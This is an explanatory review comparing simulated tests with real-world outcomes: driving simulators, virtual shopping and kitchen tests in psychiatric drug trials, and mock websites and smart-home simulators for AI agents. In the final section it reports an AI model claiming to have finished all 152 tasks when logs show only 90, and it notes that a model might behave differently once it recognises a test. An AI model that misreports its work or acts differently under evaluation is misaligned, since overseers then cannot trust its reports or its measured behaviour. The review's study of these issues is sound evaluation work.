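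Drivers did two tasks in each setting. In one, they tried to hold a steady position in the lane, and the researchers measured weaving as the standard deviation of the car's sideways position. In the other, they followed a car that kept slowing down and speeding up, and the researchers measured how long the drivers took to respond to these changes.

| Measure | Setting | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
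| Weaving (centimetres) | Road | 19.6 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Weaving (centimetres) | Simulator | 20.3 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Delay in following (seconds) | Road | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Delay in following (seconds) | Simulator | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

Weaving was similar on the road and in the simulator, and it rose with the dose in both. The higher dose increased weaving by 2.5 centimetres on the road and 3.0 in the simulator. The lower dose had a significant effect only on the road, partly because drivers' results varied more in the simulator. A safety study that used only the simulator might therefore have cleared a dose that affects driving.

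Extra variation can also make a drug look more dangerous than it is. Researchers often compare a drug's effect on weaving with the effect of alcohol at a blood level of 0.5 grams per litre. If the alcohol effect falls within the 95% interval around the drug's effect, they treat the drug's effect as serious. Extra variation widens this interval, so it can include the alcohol effect even when the drug's average effect is small.

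The car-following results from the simulator and the road agreed poorly. Drivers took longer to respond on the road and overreacted to the lead car's speed changes by about 20%, whereas in the simulator they matched the size of those changes almost exactly. In the simulator the delay in responding grew with each dose, but on the road it was longest after the lower dose. This simulator therefore gave valid average scores for weaving but not for car-following.

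It is less certain that the drug affected how drivers followed a lead car differently in the two settings. Veldstra and colleagues concluded this because they found a significant effect in one setting and not in the other, but their direct test of the difference was not significant. The tasks also differed, since the lead car travelled more slowly in the simulator and changed speed in cycles of 20 to 40 seconds, compared with 50 seconds on the road. Drivers always did the road test first, when they had had less time to tire and had slightly more THC in their blood.

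Differences between tasks may also explain an earlier mismatch between simulator and road results. Veldstra and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Volkerts's team in which sleeping pills taken the night before made people weave on a real motorway but had no detectable effect on their steering in a simulator. The motorway drive was monotonous, while the simulator task involved following curves, which may have kept drowsy people alert. A more monotonous simulated drive might have revealed the pills' effect, but a more realistic picture of the road would not have.

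### Deciding who is fit to drive

Clinics have to judge each patient's fitness to drive, which is harder to get right than a group average. Urlings, Cuenen and colleagues (2017), in *Aiding medical professionals in fitness-to-drive screenings for elderly drivers*, recruited 136 Belgian drivers over 70 who had noticed problems with their thinking or whose carers or doctors suspected a decline. The 116 who completed the study took medical and cognitive tests, drove in a simulator and then took a road test modelled on Belgium's official assessment. The road examiner judged 75 fit to drive, 19 unfit and 22 fit only with restrictions, such as staying within a set area. The researchers counted the last two groups as failures.

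The researchers looked for a few quick tests that a family doctor could use to predict the result. The best combination was an eye chart, a test of how far people could reach forward without losing their balance, and a task matching road signs to traffic situations. These tests classified 69% of people correctly, compared with 65% for predicting that everyone would pass.

Adding simulator measures raised the figure to 78.9% among those who could complete the simulator drive. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of people:

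| Prediction | Passed the road test | Failed the road test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 44 | 6 |
| Fail | 10 | 16 |

The combined tests predicted the result correctly for 60 of the 76 people. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right for 54 but would have missed all 22 who failed. The combined tests identified 16 of those 22, but they also wrongly flagged 10 people who passed, so a doctor who took away licences on this evidence alone would often be wrong.

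Urlings and colleagues suggest a more cautious use, in which doctors would accept the prediction only when it was fairly certain and send everyone else for a road test. About half the drivers could then skip it. Among drivers cleared under the stricter threshold, 94% passed the road test.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work with new patients, because the researchers tried about eight kinds of simulator measure, kept those most closely related to the road result, and tested the prediction on the same people. Only one measure, the distance driven along the slip road before joining the motorway, differed significantly between those who passed and those who failed. An observer's ratings of the whole simulated drive did not significantly improve on the quick tests.

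Costello, Barco and colleagues (2024), in *Older adult driving performance assessed under simulated and on-road conditions*, found only modest agreement between simulated and on-road driving in 61 drivers aged 66 to 92. They used the same error-recording system in both settings, which ruled out different scoring methods as a possible reason for the disagreement. They concluded that simulated driving is not a clear proxy for driving on the road.

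Driving in the simulator seems to have drawn on partly different abilities from driving on the road. In both settings, performance was related to basic cognition and to the Useful Field of View test, which measures how quickly people take in what is in front of them. But physical mobility and spatial reasoning were related to performance only in the simulator, while age and the simpler part of the Trail Making Test were related to it only on the road. Costello and colleagues studied healthy older people, and simulator and road results might agree better in a group that included some clearly unsafe drivers.

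How well a simulator predicts the road performance of patients with neurological conditions depends on the condition. After a stroke, tests of attention and executive functions have generally predicted it better than simulators have. *Screening Fitness to Drive After Stroke Across Demographic Subgroups* (2025) includes a 1988 study in which 38 patients were rated pass, borderline or fail on both a simulator and a road test. Agreement between the two ratings was 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Later simulators have often done better, though stroke researchers still advise against relying on a simulator alone.

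The results for Parkinson's disease are more encouraging. Devos's team correctly classified 90% of patients as passing or failing a road test from four clinical measures, including how long they had had the disease and how well they could see faint contrasts. Adding a simulator score raised this to 97.5%. Most studies that combine cognitive tests with a simulator find that the combination predicts best. However, adding any measure can be expected to improve predictions somewhat for the patients used to develop them, so the combination needs testing on new patients.

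### Drivers who feel sick

Like headsets, simulators can make some people ill, and researchers usually leave these people out of the analysis. Aksan and colleagues excluded 28 people, about a quarter of those they tested. Urlings and colleagues lost 37 of their 116 drivers, almost a third.

Published accuracy figures cover only the people whose simulator results are usable. If 100 patients like those in the Belgian study came to a clinic, about 32 would feel too ill to produce a usable result. The tests would correctly classify 78.9% of the other 68, or about 54 people. The clinic would therefore get a correct answer with the simulator's help for just over half its patients, and would still have to assess the 32 some other way.

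Excluding people who feel sick also skews the results if they drive differently from those who don't. Aksan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in age, years of driving or scores on a cognitive screening test, but these comparisons can't show whether they drove equally well. The Belgian figures suggest that people who feel sick may drive worse. Of the 76 people in the final analysis, 22 (29%) failed the road test. Of the 40 who completed the study but were not in that analysis, nearly all because of simulator sickness, 19 (48%) failed. With numbers this small, the gap could be partly chance, but if it is real, the simulator was less usable for people who failed the road test, whom the clinic most needed to identify.

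Designers can reduce sickness by making the drive gentler, but this may remove the parts that best reveal unsafe driving. Turning is especially likely to make people ill, so the Belgian drivers never turned left across traffic. They stopped before the turn and told the researchers which gap between oncoming cars they would have chosen. Someone might choose a sensible gap and still turn too slowly to use it. Urlings and colleagues acknowledge that driving straight ahead left out many of the harder parts of driving, such as finding the way, and that the scenarios may have been too easy.

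Far fewer people can drop out when drives are short and the equipment is simple. In *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination*, Grethlein, Winston and colleagues (2020) analysed a virtual test that usually takes under 15 minutes and uses an ordinary monitor with an off-the-shelf steering wheel and pedals. Of 4,643 licence applicants, 6.3% failed to finish, for several reasons that included feeling sick. New drivers may tolerate simulators better than people over 70 do, so the same equipment might not suit a memory clinic.

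### Predicting later crashes

All the applicants in that study then took the state's road examination, and neither they nor the examiners knew their virtual results. About a quarter failed. The virtual test correctly predicted the outcome for 76% of the 4,308 people with complete data, barely more than the 75% expected from predicting that everyone would pass. But the applicants it marked as likely to fail failed about three times as often as the others. Its predictions could help a licensing office decide whom to advise to practise more, but they would not justify cancelling anyone's road test.

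A road test is itself only a substitute for the outcome that matters most, whether people crash. Few researchers had followed drivers long enough to find this out by 2020, when a review by Caffò and colleagues listed the lack of studies predicting collisions among the field's main problems.

The largest study since then, *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023) by Elizabeth Walshe and colleagues, linked the virtual driving test results of 16,914 newly licensed Ohio drivers under 25 to later police crash records. Drivers with no issues on the test had a crash risk 10% below average, while those with major issues and dangerous behaviour had one 11% above average (95% interval 1% to 22%). The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and neighbourhood wealth.

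The test therefore predicts real crashes, but only weakly. If 10 in 100 average new drivers crashed over some period, about 9 in 100 of the best group and about 11 in 100 of the worst would crash. Getting a licence at 18 was associated with a risk 16% above average, a larger increase than for the worst test result. Crashes are hard to predict from any test of skill because they also depend on other drivers, the weather and how much a person drives. Walshe and colleagues recommend that future studies examine how risk changes with time and with the amount of driving.

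Some of the researchers also stood to gain from a good result. Medical Xpress' *Virtual driving assessment predicts risk of crashing for newly licensed teen drivers* (2023) discloses that Flaura Winston, who worked on the study, helped invent such a test and has an ownership interest in Diagnostic Driving, which supplies it. Using police records as the outcome partly protects against bias, because the company does not control who crashes.

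In a smaller study of older drivers, *Simulator driving performance predicts accident reports five years later* (Hoffman and McDowd, 2010) followed 114 people who had driven in a low-fidelity simulator. Those who had driven poorly in it were significantly more likely to have an accident over the next five years for which they were at least partly to blame. Simulator results were not related to the accidents participants reported for the three years before the test, possibly because people forgot or concealed them, or because their driving had declined only recently. A quarter of the original participants dropped out of the follow-up, and if they included many of the worst drivers, the link with later accidents could be stronger or weaker than it appears.

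## Prediction of everyday functioning and use in clinical trials

Walshe and colleagues could check a virtual driving test against later crashes because the police record them, but nobody keeps comparable records of everyday mistakes such as missing a bus or burning dinner. To find out whether a virtual shopping trip predicts how people manage at home, researchers need another criterion, meaning an outside measure to check the test against. They usually ask the patient, a relative or a clinician.

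### One shopping trip and three other measures

The largest check of this kind appeared in October 2026. Klein and colleagues pooled data from about 1,800 people with schizophrenia who had taken the VRFCAT, the tablet shopping trip, in three international drug trials, and compared their scores with three other measures.

The MATRICS Consensus Cognitive Battery (MCCB) is a set of ten standard tests of memory, attention, speed, problem solving and social understanding. The Schizophrenia Cognition Rating Scale (SCoRS) is an interview about 20 kinds of cognitive difficulty and how much they affect daily life. According to the EU Clinical Trials Register, the interviewer separately questions the patient and someone who knows the patient, then combines their answers into one score. PRECIS is a questionnaire in which patients rate their own difficulties.

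The table lists correlations without regard to each scale's direction, so a larger number always means closer agreement with the VRFCAT. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance the two measures share.

| Measure | Correlation at start of trial | Correlation at week 26 | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive battery (MCCB) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 42 to 45% |
| Interview rating (SCoRS) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 7 to 8% |
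| Patients' own reports (PRECIS) | 0.09 | 0.11 | about 1% |

A patient who outperformed 84% of the others on the virtual shopping trip would, on average, have a better interview rating than only about 60% of them. Scores on the trip are almost unrelated to how patients describe their own difficulties.

Klein and colleagues had expected correlations between 0.40 and 0.80, and only the correlation with the battery fell in that range. They still conclude that the results confirm the test's validity, citing its agreement with the battery and with an older role-play test of everyday skills. People take both of those tests in a clinic, so agreement with them is weak evidence about how people function outside it.

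Some of the researchers work for companies with an interest in the result, including Boehringer Ingelheim, which ran the three trials, and WCG, whose staff work on the VRFCAT. Another co-author, Richard Keefe, led the main earlier validation of the VRFCAT and developed the interview rating. These ties are a reason to read the favourable conclusions with care, but the paper reports the weak correlations in full.

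### A repeat of the battery, or a poor yardstick?

One explanation for this pattern is that the VRFCAT mostly measures what the battery measures. Their correlation of 0.65 is high for two tests that both contain random error. Correcting for the error in the VRFCAT alone would raise it to about 0.74.

There is some evidence that the battery and the VRFCAT do not measure the same thing. González-Blanch and colleagues describe a 2020 analysis by Harvey's team that looked for the fewest underlying abilities that could explain people's scores. One ability was enough to explain scores on the battery and the role-play test, but explaining scores on the battery and the VRFCAT took two, which were moderately correlated. However, the second ability might be skill with a tablet or familiarity with bus timetables, and the analysis does not show that it matters in everyday life.

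The other explanation is that the ratings are poor measures of everyday functioning. Caporusso, Melillo and colleagues (2025), in *Current limitations in technology-based cognitive assessment for severe mental illnesses*, list several reasons to doubt such ratings. People with depressive symptoms tend to complain more about their thinking, while people whose thinking has declined slowly may not notice. Relatives differ in how well they know the patient, and some patients have nobody to ask. Klein and colleagues add that two performance tests tend to agree partly because they use the same method.

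The choice of patients may also have weakened the link with the ratings. The trials included only people whom the investigator judged to have trouble with day-to-day activities. Leaving out people who manage well narrows the range of everyday functioning, which usually lowers a correlation.

Both explanations could be partly true. What would help most to separate them is the correlation between the battery and the interview rating, which Klein and colleagues do not give in their paper. If a clinic already uses the battery, the VRFCAT is worth adding only if it improves the prediction. Let a be the correlation between the VRFCAT and the battery (0.65), b the battery's correlation with the rating, and c the VRFCAT's correlation with the rating (0.26). The extra share of variance that the VRFCAT explains is:

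(c − ab)² ÷ (1 − a²)

The table tries several values for the missing correlation, b.

| Battery's correlation with the rating | Variance explained by the battery alone | Extra variance explained by adding the VRFCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.25 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.30 | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.40 | 16.0% | 0% |

The top row fits a theory that the VRFCAT's developers favour, in which cognition affects daily life through functional capacity. If cognition had no other effect on daily life, and the VRFCAT measured functional capacity perfectly, the battery would correlate only about 0.17 with the rating and would add nothing to the VRFCAT's prediction of it. In the bottom row, the VRFCAT adds nothing to the battery's prediction.

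Other studies suggest that the true figure lies in between. Jespersen and colleagues cite research in which standard batteries explained 5 to 21% of the variance in daily functioning, in line with what Chaytor and colleagues found. These percentages correspond to correlations of 0.22 to 0.46. If b is in that range, the VRFCAT adds at most about 2.4 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the research was on people without neurological illness and used other measures of functioning.

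Random error in the interview rating lowers b and c in the same proportion, so it makes any real contribution from the VRFCAT look smaller but cannot hide it completely in a large enough sample. Bias is a more serious problem. If interviewers rate gloomy patients as more impaired than they are, both tests may seem to predict functioning less well than they do, and not necessarily by the same amount.

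### Choosing an everyday criterion

US regulators want a measure of daily life in these trials because a drug could raise test scores without helping anybody live independently. *Assessing the inter-rater reliability of the Schizophrenia Cognition Rating Scale* explains that Keefe's team created the interview-based scale because regulators doubted whether performance tests look relevant to patients' lives. *European Psychiatric Association guidance on assessment of cognitive impairment in schizophrenia* adds that an interviewer can ask directly whether life has become easier, whereas there is no general agreement on how large a gain on a performance test must be to matter.

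Watching people do chores avoids the problem of poor insight. In the Assessment of Motor and Process Skills (AMPS), a specially certified occupational therapist observes someone doing household tasks. The therapist's time is expensive, however. A person may also cook carefully with a therapist in the room but rarely cook at home. Observed chores therefore still partly measure what people can do rather than what they usually do, although they are much closer to daily life than a test on a tablet.

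Facts about a person's life, such as whether they have a job or live alone, are harder to dispute. But they also depend on local rents, disability benefits and whether a parent has a spare room, so a test that predicted them poorly might still be a good test of ability.

Researchers can also use phones to send people a few questions or a short task several times a day, or to record their movements and typing in the background. Caporusso and colleagues point out that people may skip the prompts when they are tired or busy, which is when lapses are most likely. Movement data are easy to misread, because somebody who seldom leaves home may lack motivation, have a physical disability or be short of money.

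No single measure here could serve as the standard for validation, as the road test does for driving simulators. Using several measures with different weaknesses would be more convincing. If VRFCAT scores predicted observed cooking, employment and a relative's rating after researchers controlled for battery scores, a weakness in any one measure would be unlikely to explain the result.

### Stable for groups, unstable for individuals

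A test cannot predict anything well if its scores change at random from week to week. Klein and colleagues could measure this well because patients took the VRFCAT twice, four to five weeks apart, before receiving any treatment. The reliability was 0.78, meaning about 78% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between patients. Reliability ranged from 0.67 in China to 0.79 in Europe.

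That is good enough for comparing large groups, but less so for a clinician assessing one patient. Individual changes between the two sessions had a standard deviation of 13.9 T-score points, so about 95% of untreated patients would change by no more than roughly 27 points in either direction. A patient who gained 20 points after starting a new drug might not have improved at all.

The average score fell by only about one point between the sessions. The paper calls this an improvement, although a higher score is better on this scale. Patients did not benefit from practice, at least over the first two sessions.

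Average scores differed much more between regions. Patients in Japan averaged about 48, close to the healthy average of 50, compared with 41 in the United States, 40 in Europe, 33 in China and 28 in Latin America. The 20-point gap between Japan and Latin America is larger than the gap between patients and healthy people in Keefe's earlier study. González-Blanch and colleagues cite international research that found modest regional differences by comparison, so the trials may have recruited different kinds of patients in different regions. Klein and colleagues note that scores on the cognitive battery also differed by region, which fits that explanation. Schooling and experience with tablets could also matter. Researchers would need to test healthy people from each region to tell these explanations apart.

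The very low scores described earlier, some below −100, make all these figures harder to interpret. At the start of the trials the patients' mean score was 35 and their median was 40, because a minority with extremely slow times pulled the mean down. At least half the patients needed the program to move them on from a failed objective no more often than a typical healthy person does. If some of the slowest patients had misunderstood the instructions, as Klein and colleagues suggest, their scores are weak evidence of whether they can shop.

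Extreme scores can also strongly affect the kind of correlation that Klein and colleagues used. González-Blanch and colleagues recommend rank-based statistics for VRFCAT times, because the slowest person ranks last whether they took twenty minutes or an hour. Their own rank correlations with cognitive tests were only small to moderate, although they used a different battery.

Klein and colleagues propose that future studies set a limit in advance on how many times the program can move a person on, and exclude anyone who exceeds it. This would remove some meaningless scores, but it might also exclude the patients who most need help, because someone who cannot follow the instructions for a simulated bus trip may well have trouble with a real one. It would be safer for the examiner to check that the patient has understood and repeat the tutorial if necessary, and for studies to report the results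 with and without the exclusions.

### Telling patients from healthy people

The best-known evidence for the VRFCAT comes from Keefe and colleagues (2016), who compared 158 people with schizophrenia and 165 without it. The patients' average T-score was 32.5 and the healthy group's was 49.7, a difference of 1.21 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would do worse than a randomly chosen healthy person about 80% of the time. VRFCAT scores correlated 0.68 with the cognitive battery and 0.58 with the role-play test.

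A difference of this size doesn't establish much, because almost any demanding timed test would separate people with schizophrenia from healthy volunteers, even a test unrelated to shopping. The two groups differ in medication, schooling, sleep, motivation and general speed, among other things. Clinicians also seldom need a shopping test to identify schizophrenia.

The battery seems to distinguish patients from healthy people at least as well as the VRFCAT does. In one of the three drug trials, patients averaged just under 30 on the battery at the start, about 20 points below the healthy average, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register. Across the three trials, patients averaged about 15 points below the healthy average on the VRFCAT. The comparison is only approximate because the two tests have different norms, but it gives no reason to prefer the VRFCAT for this purpose.

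In Spain, González-Blanch and colleagues tested 215 people with psychosis and 155 healthy people. The best cutoff time, 732 seconds, identified 80% of the patients but also flagged 36% of the healthy group (about 55 people). Among the 99 patients in the early stages of psychosis, the times for the 12 objectives were only weakly related (their internal consistency was 0.34, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). Combining them into a single score may therefore make little sense for people who have recently become ill.

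The Spanish researchers did not measure how participants functioned in daily life, as they acknowledge. Their conclusion that the VRFCAT is promising for assessing patients' functional recovery therefore rests mainly on evidence from other studies.

Differences among patients are more informative. In the drug trials, clinicians rated how ill each patient was, though not how independently the patient lived. At the start, the 706 patients rated mild averaged 40 on the VRFCAT, the 929 rated moderate averaged 32 and the 90 rated severe averaged 21. The trend was clear, but the groups overlapped so much that a randomly chosen moderate patient would do worse than a randomly chosen mild one only about 60% of the time.

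A small study found a stronger link with daily life. Klein and colleagues describe work by Ventura's team with 42 people in the first years of schizophrenia, in which VRFCAT scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.70 with several measures, including a rating of how people managed at work and socially. For a sample this small, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.43 runs from about 0.15 to 0.65. That range includes the 0.26 from the much larger trials, so the two results may not disagree.

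### A virtual kitchen and a real one

CAVIR, the headset test that takes place in a virtual kitchen, has evidence that the VRFCAT lacks. Jespersen and colleagues report that in their earlier study, CAVIR scores were moderately related to patients' AMPS scores for household tasks, whereas scores on standard neuropsychological tests were not. CAVIR also distinguished patients who could hold a regular job from those who couldn't.

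A result like this would justify a virtual test, because it suggests that the virtual kitchen picks up something about daily activities that the desk tests miss. But with only 70 patients, a correlation of 0.24 is statistically significant and one of 0.23 is not, so the link with CAVIR may not be the stronger one. Comparing the two correlations directly in a larger group would help settle this. The occupational therapist also watched patients in a standardised test kitchen, which tells us more about their ability to cook than about how often they do it.

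Their 2025 study asked a different question, namely which CAVIR score should make a clinician suspect a cognitive problem. Jespersen and colleagues tested 68 outpatients with bipolar disorder and compared CAVIR with a short paper test. They counted patients as impaired if they scored at least one standard deviation below healthy people on paper. A CAVIR total of 64 or less gave the best balance. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients:

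| CAVIR total | Impaired on the paper test | Not impaired on the paper test |
|---|---|---|
| 64 or less | 18 | 13 |
| Above 64 | 6 | 31 |

CAVIR identified three-quarters of the impaired patients, but 13 of the 31 people it flagged had done adequately on the paper tests. In a second group of 70 patients with various diagnoses, the researchers compared CAVIR with a full test battery. The best cut-off was almost the same (66), and the results were slightly better.

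Jespersen and colleagues suggest that CAVIR may flag some of these extra patients because it is sensitive to everyday difficulties that the paper test misses. If so, CAVIR scores should track everyday functioning well, and in this study they didn't. The scores had a correlation of −0.29 with an interviewer's rating of functioning (a higher rating means more disability), so they explained only about 8% of the variance in that rating. The correlation was no longer significant after adjusting for age and depressive symptoms. The researchers point out that the rating also covers things like relationships, which depend on much more than cognition.

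If a virtual test and a paper test give different results, that doesn't favour the virtual test unless other evidence shows that its result was right. An occupational therapist could have checked this for these 13 patients by watching them cook.

The individual parts of CAVIR also need checking against daily life. The 70 patients in the mixed group had the same average score as healthy people on the planning subtask (6.1), but did worse on the other four subtasks. The planning subtask may be too short or too variable to detect a difference, or these patients may have planned as well as the healthy people. Clinicians should be wary of using it to decide whether someone can organise a meal.

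### What happened in the drug trials

The three trials that supplied Klein and colleagues' data tested iclepertin, a daily pill intended to improve thinking in people with schizophrenia. *Development of the novel GlyT1 inhibitor, iclepertin (BI 425809)* reports an earlier trial in which 509 patients took one of four doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the two highest doses improved most on the cognitive battery. *Efficacy and safety of iclepertin (BI 425809) with adjunctive computerized cognitive training* reports a smaller trial that combined the drug with computerised brain training and found no benefit on the battery, the interview rating or the VRFCAT.

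The three large trials, CONNEX-1, 2 and 3, then gave 1,836 patients either 10 milligrams of iclepertin or a placebo for 26 weeks. The cognitive battery was the main outcome, and the VRFCAT was a key secondary outcome. The sponsor published the first two sets of results in two EU Clinical Trials Register entries with nearly identical titles, *A phase III randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled parallel group trial* (2025) and *A phase III randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, parallel group trial* (2025). The table shows how much more the iclepertin group improved than the placebo group, in T-score points, with 95% intervals. The last row combines the trials, giving more weight to the more precise results.

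| Trial | Cognitive battery | VRFCAT |
|---|---|---|
| CONNEX-1 | 0.1 (−0.8 to 0.9) | −0.5 (−2.8 to 1.7) |
| CONNEX-2 | 0.7 (−0.2 to 1.7) | 0.3 (−1.8 to 2.4) |
| CONNEX-3 | −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.5) | −1.2 (−3.3 to 0.9) |
| Combined | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.7) | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.8) |

The drug did not work. The interview ratings and patients' own reports showed no benefit either. Boehringer Ingelheim called the findings disappointing, and Fierce Biotech's *Boehringer's phase 3 schizophrenia program misses primary goal* reports that the company immediately stopped a long-term extension study.

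For the group as a whole, the combined interval for the VRFCAT rules out an average benefit of more than about one point. But the VRFCAT was less precise than the battery, so a trial that relied on the VRFCAT would need two to three times as many patients to detect a benefit of the same size relative to the spread of patients' scores.

Patients on the placebo improved too, by 3.0 to 3.7 points on the VRFCAT over the 26 weeks, and also on the battery and the interview rating. Practice and regular attention from the trial staff may each account for some of this, although scores had not risen between the first two sessions. Without a placebo group, researchers could easily have attributed the treated patients' whole gain to the drug.

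### Whether the test can detect a treatment that works

These trials cannot show whether the VRFCAT can detect an effective treatment. If iclepertin has no effect on cognition, both a perfect test of functional capacity and a useless one would have shown no difference between the groups.

The only positive evidence Klein and colleagues offer that the VRFCAT is sensitive to intervention comes from a study of online training in social skills such as reading other people's emotions. Patients did the training or played ordinary computer games for 8 to 12 weeks. Those who did the training improved more on the VRFCAT, by about 58 seconds. The result was significant on its own (p = 0.025), but not after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Klein and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they say that research has shown the VRFCAT to be sensitive to intervention. Later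 in the paper, they say that work on its sensitivity to drugs is still under way.

Regulators have not approved any drug for cognitive impairment in schizophrenia, so researchers cannot check whether the VRFCAT detects improvement by giving it to patients taking a drug that is known to help. Until a drug is shown to work, drug trials alone cannot establish whether a negative VRFCAT result means that the drug did not help or that the test missed its benefit.

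Cognitive training may be a better way to find out. Jespersen, Lumbye and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of immersive virtual reality-based cognitive remediation*, say that such training is well established to improve cognition and functioning in people with psychosis, but that the gains often carry over only partly to daily life. Their paper describes a planned trial of 66 patients with mood or psychotic disorders. Half will spend four weeks practising everyday tasks in a headset, including cooking in a virtual kitchen and shopping in a virtual supermarket. The main outcome is the CAVIR score.

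A gain on CAVIR could be hard to interpret, because people who have practised in one virtual kitchen may do better in another without cooking any better at home. The researchers have partly allowed for this. The comparison group also uses a headset, so familiarity with the equipment should not favour either group. An occupational therapist will also observe every patient in a real test kitchen before the training, just after it and three months later. If the trained patients improve in both kitchens, that would be good evidence that CAVIR can detect a useful change, but if they improve only in the virtual one, the gain may come from practice with virtual kitchens.

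## Mock environments for AI agents compared with live use

An AI agent that reliably buys train tickets on a copy of a booking site may still fail on the real one, just as a patient who improves in a virtual kitchen may cook no better at home. As with virtual shops, success rates on a mock site might differ from those on the live site but still rank agents in the same order (relative validity without absolute validity), or both the rates and the ranking might be wrong.

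### How a mock website becomes a test

Evaluators usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where an agent can act without affecting real systems. They build a copy of a website or office system, stock it with products or files, and give the agent a task in ordinary language. If the task involves another person, such as a customer or colleague, a language model called a simulated user often plays that role. An automatic grader then checks whether the agent completed the task. The software resets the environment before the next run so that changes made in one run don't affect another.

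WebArena (2023), an influential early mock environment, had 812 tasks on five self-hosted sites (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *ClawBench*). Its grader checks fixed details, such as a page's address or an element on the page, so it can fail runs that completed the task. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which people judged 55% of Claude 3.7's WebArena runs successful, while only 31% passed under the official rules. The ranking of models also changed, with GPT-4o ahead of Qwen2.5-VL by 42% to 33% when people judged the runs, but Qwen ahead by 30% to 26% under the rules.

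*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) instead grades the agent's actions from a log. Its six mock sites are in Russian and cover a marketplace, a bookshop, grocery delivery, rail tickets, hotel search and stored documents. They imitate well-known platforms, but the researchers removed the brand names and invented authors and titles for the bookshop so that a model would gain less from having memorised the originals. Whenever an agent does something meaningful, such as choosing a city or adding an item to the basket, the page sends a record to the log. The grader compares these records with a list of conditions, without examining the screen or using another model as a judge.

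One task is to buy an economy-fare ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg for one passenger. The task has seven conditions. The table shows an invented run in which the agent chooses the wrong fare.

| Condition | What the log records | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the departure city | Moscow | Yes |
| Choose the arrival city | St Petersburg | Yes |
| Choose a date | 4 October | Yes |
| Choose a train | Morning train | Yes |
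| Choose the economy fare | Business fare | No |
| Put the ticket in the basket | One ticket added | Yes |
| Pay | Payment accepted | Yes |

The agent scores zero because it has to meet every condition. Someone who asked for a cheap ticket would probably agree with that score. The developer can also see from the log which step went wrong, whereas a grader that checks only the final page might show only that the purchase failed.

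Each run has its own web address, data and log, so several agents can take the test at once without interfering with one another. Booking sites refuse dates in the past, so the software moves expired dates forward in both the instructions and the conditions. The grader normally uses the last quantity recorded, so an agent that puts two cartons of milk in the basket and then adds a third fails a task that asked for two.

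The grader generally ignores the order of logged events, so it can't assess a task that is mainly about doing things in the right order. An agent could also trigger the right events without understanding the request, although this is unlikely when the conditions specify an exact product, date and fare.

Of the 152 tasks, 87 are copies of others, usually with a single control changed. For example, one version of a rail task has a pop-up calendar and another has a box for typing the date. The instructions and conditions stay the same, so any difference in success should come from the control. Comparing the copies could help test how much an agent depends on a particular page design, but Emelyanov and colleagues have not yet published separate results for them.

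### Which model wins depends on the harness

A language model needs a harness to use a web page. This is software that passes it the page's contents and turns its replies into clicks and typing. With the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6 Luna reported finishing all 152 tasks, but the log showed that it had finished only 90. With the OpenHands harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash finished 87 tasks but didn't report finishing 18 of them. Success rates based on the agents' own reports would be 100% for Luna and 46% for Flash, compared with 59% and 57% based on the log.

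The harness can also change which model scores highest. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of three models completed with each of three harnesses.

| Harness | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | 82.2 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| Browser Use | 71.1 | 70.4 | 78.9 |
| OpenHands | 57.2 | 62.5 | 45.4 |

Each model scores higher with one of the two harnesses. Every score comes from a single run of the 152 tasks, so GPT's five-point lead with OpenHands could easily be luck, but DeepSeek's fall from 79% to 45% between harnesses is much too large for that. A ranking obtained with one harness may therefore not hold with another, even on the same mock sites.

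Emelyanov and colleagues did not run the same tasks on real websites, so it is unknown whether the success rates or rankings they reported would hold there. Their mock sites also lack some features that make real sites difficult, including defences against bots, real payments and content that changes from day to day. A model might also recognise a mock site as a test and behave differently.

### Lamps that were slow to go dark

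In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) sent the same commands to a smart-home simulator called SimuHome and to lamps in a real smart home, which they monitored with a camera. Before the trials, they checked whether the camera images showed clearly if the lamps were on or off in that day's light, and they discarded sessions that failed this check. The 240 main lamp trials used a fixed plan of commands, so they tested the simulator rather than an AI agent's decisions.

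The simulator passed all 240 trials. Whether the real home passed depended on what the researchers checked and how soon.

| Check in the real home | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| Command reported as complete | 240 |
| Software reports the right state | 20 |
| Camera sees the right state at the set moment | 42 |
| Lamp in the right state after settling | 0 |

The 42 failures the camera caught all lasted less than a second. They occurred only after commands to switch a lamp off, and only in checks made within about a quarter of a second. Most householders would say these lamps worked, and the simulator was right every time about whether the light ended up off.

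A delay this short matters more to an agent that checks the result immediately and then acts on it. The researchers are more concerned about appliances such as a heater on a smart plug, where the software may have only the plug's own report to rely on. They tested lamps because a failure would do no harm, so they have not shown how often a heater would stay on.

An agent's score in a simulator can also depend on when its work is graded. Zhan and colleagues cite a result from SimuHome's developers, in which waiting three seconds before grading raised one agent's success on lighting tasks from 44% to 62%. Two evaluators could therefore report quite different scores for the same agent without either making a mistake.

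A second simulator did not help. It agreed with SimuHome in every case that both could judge. Across 120 of those cases, the camera showed 21 brief failures that both simulators had passed, so their agreement was not independent evidence about the real lamps.

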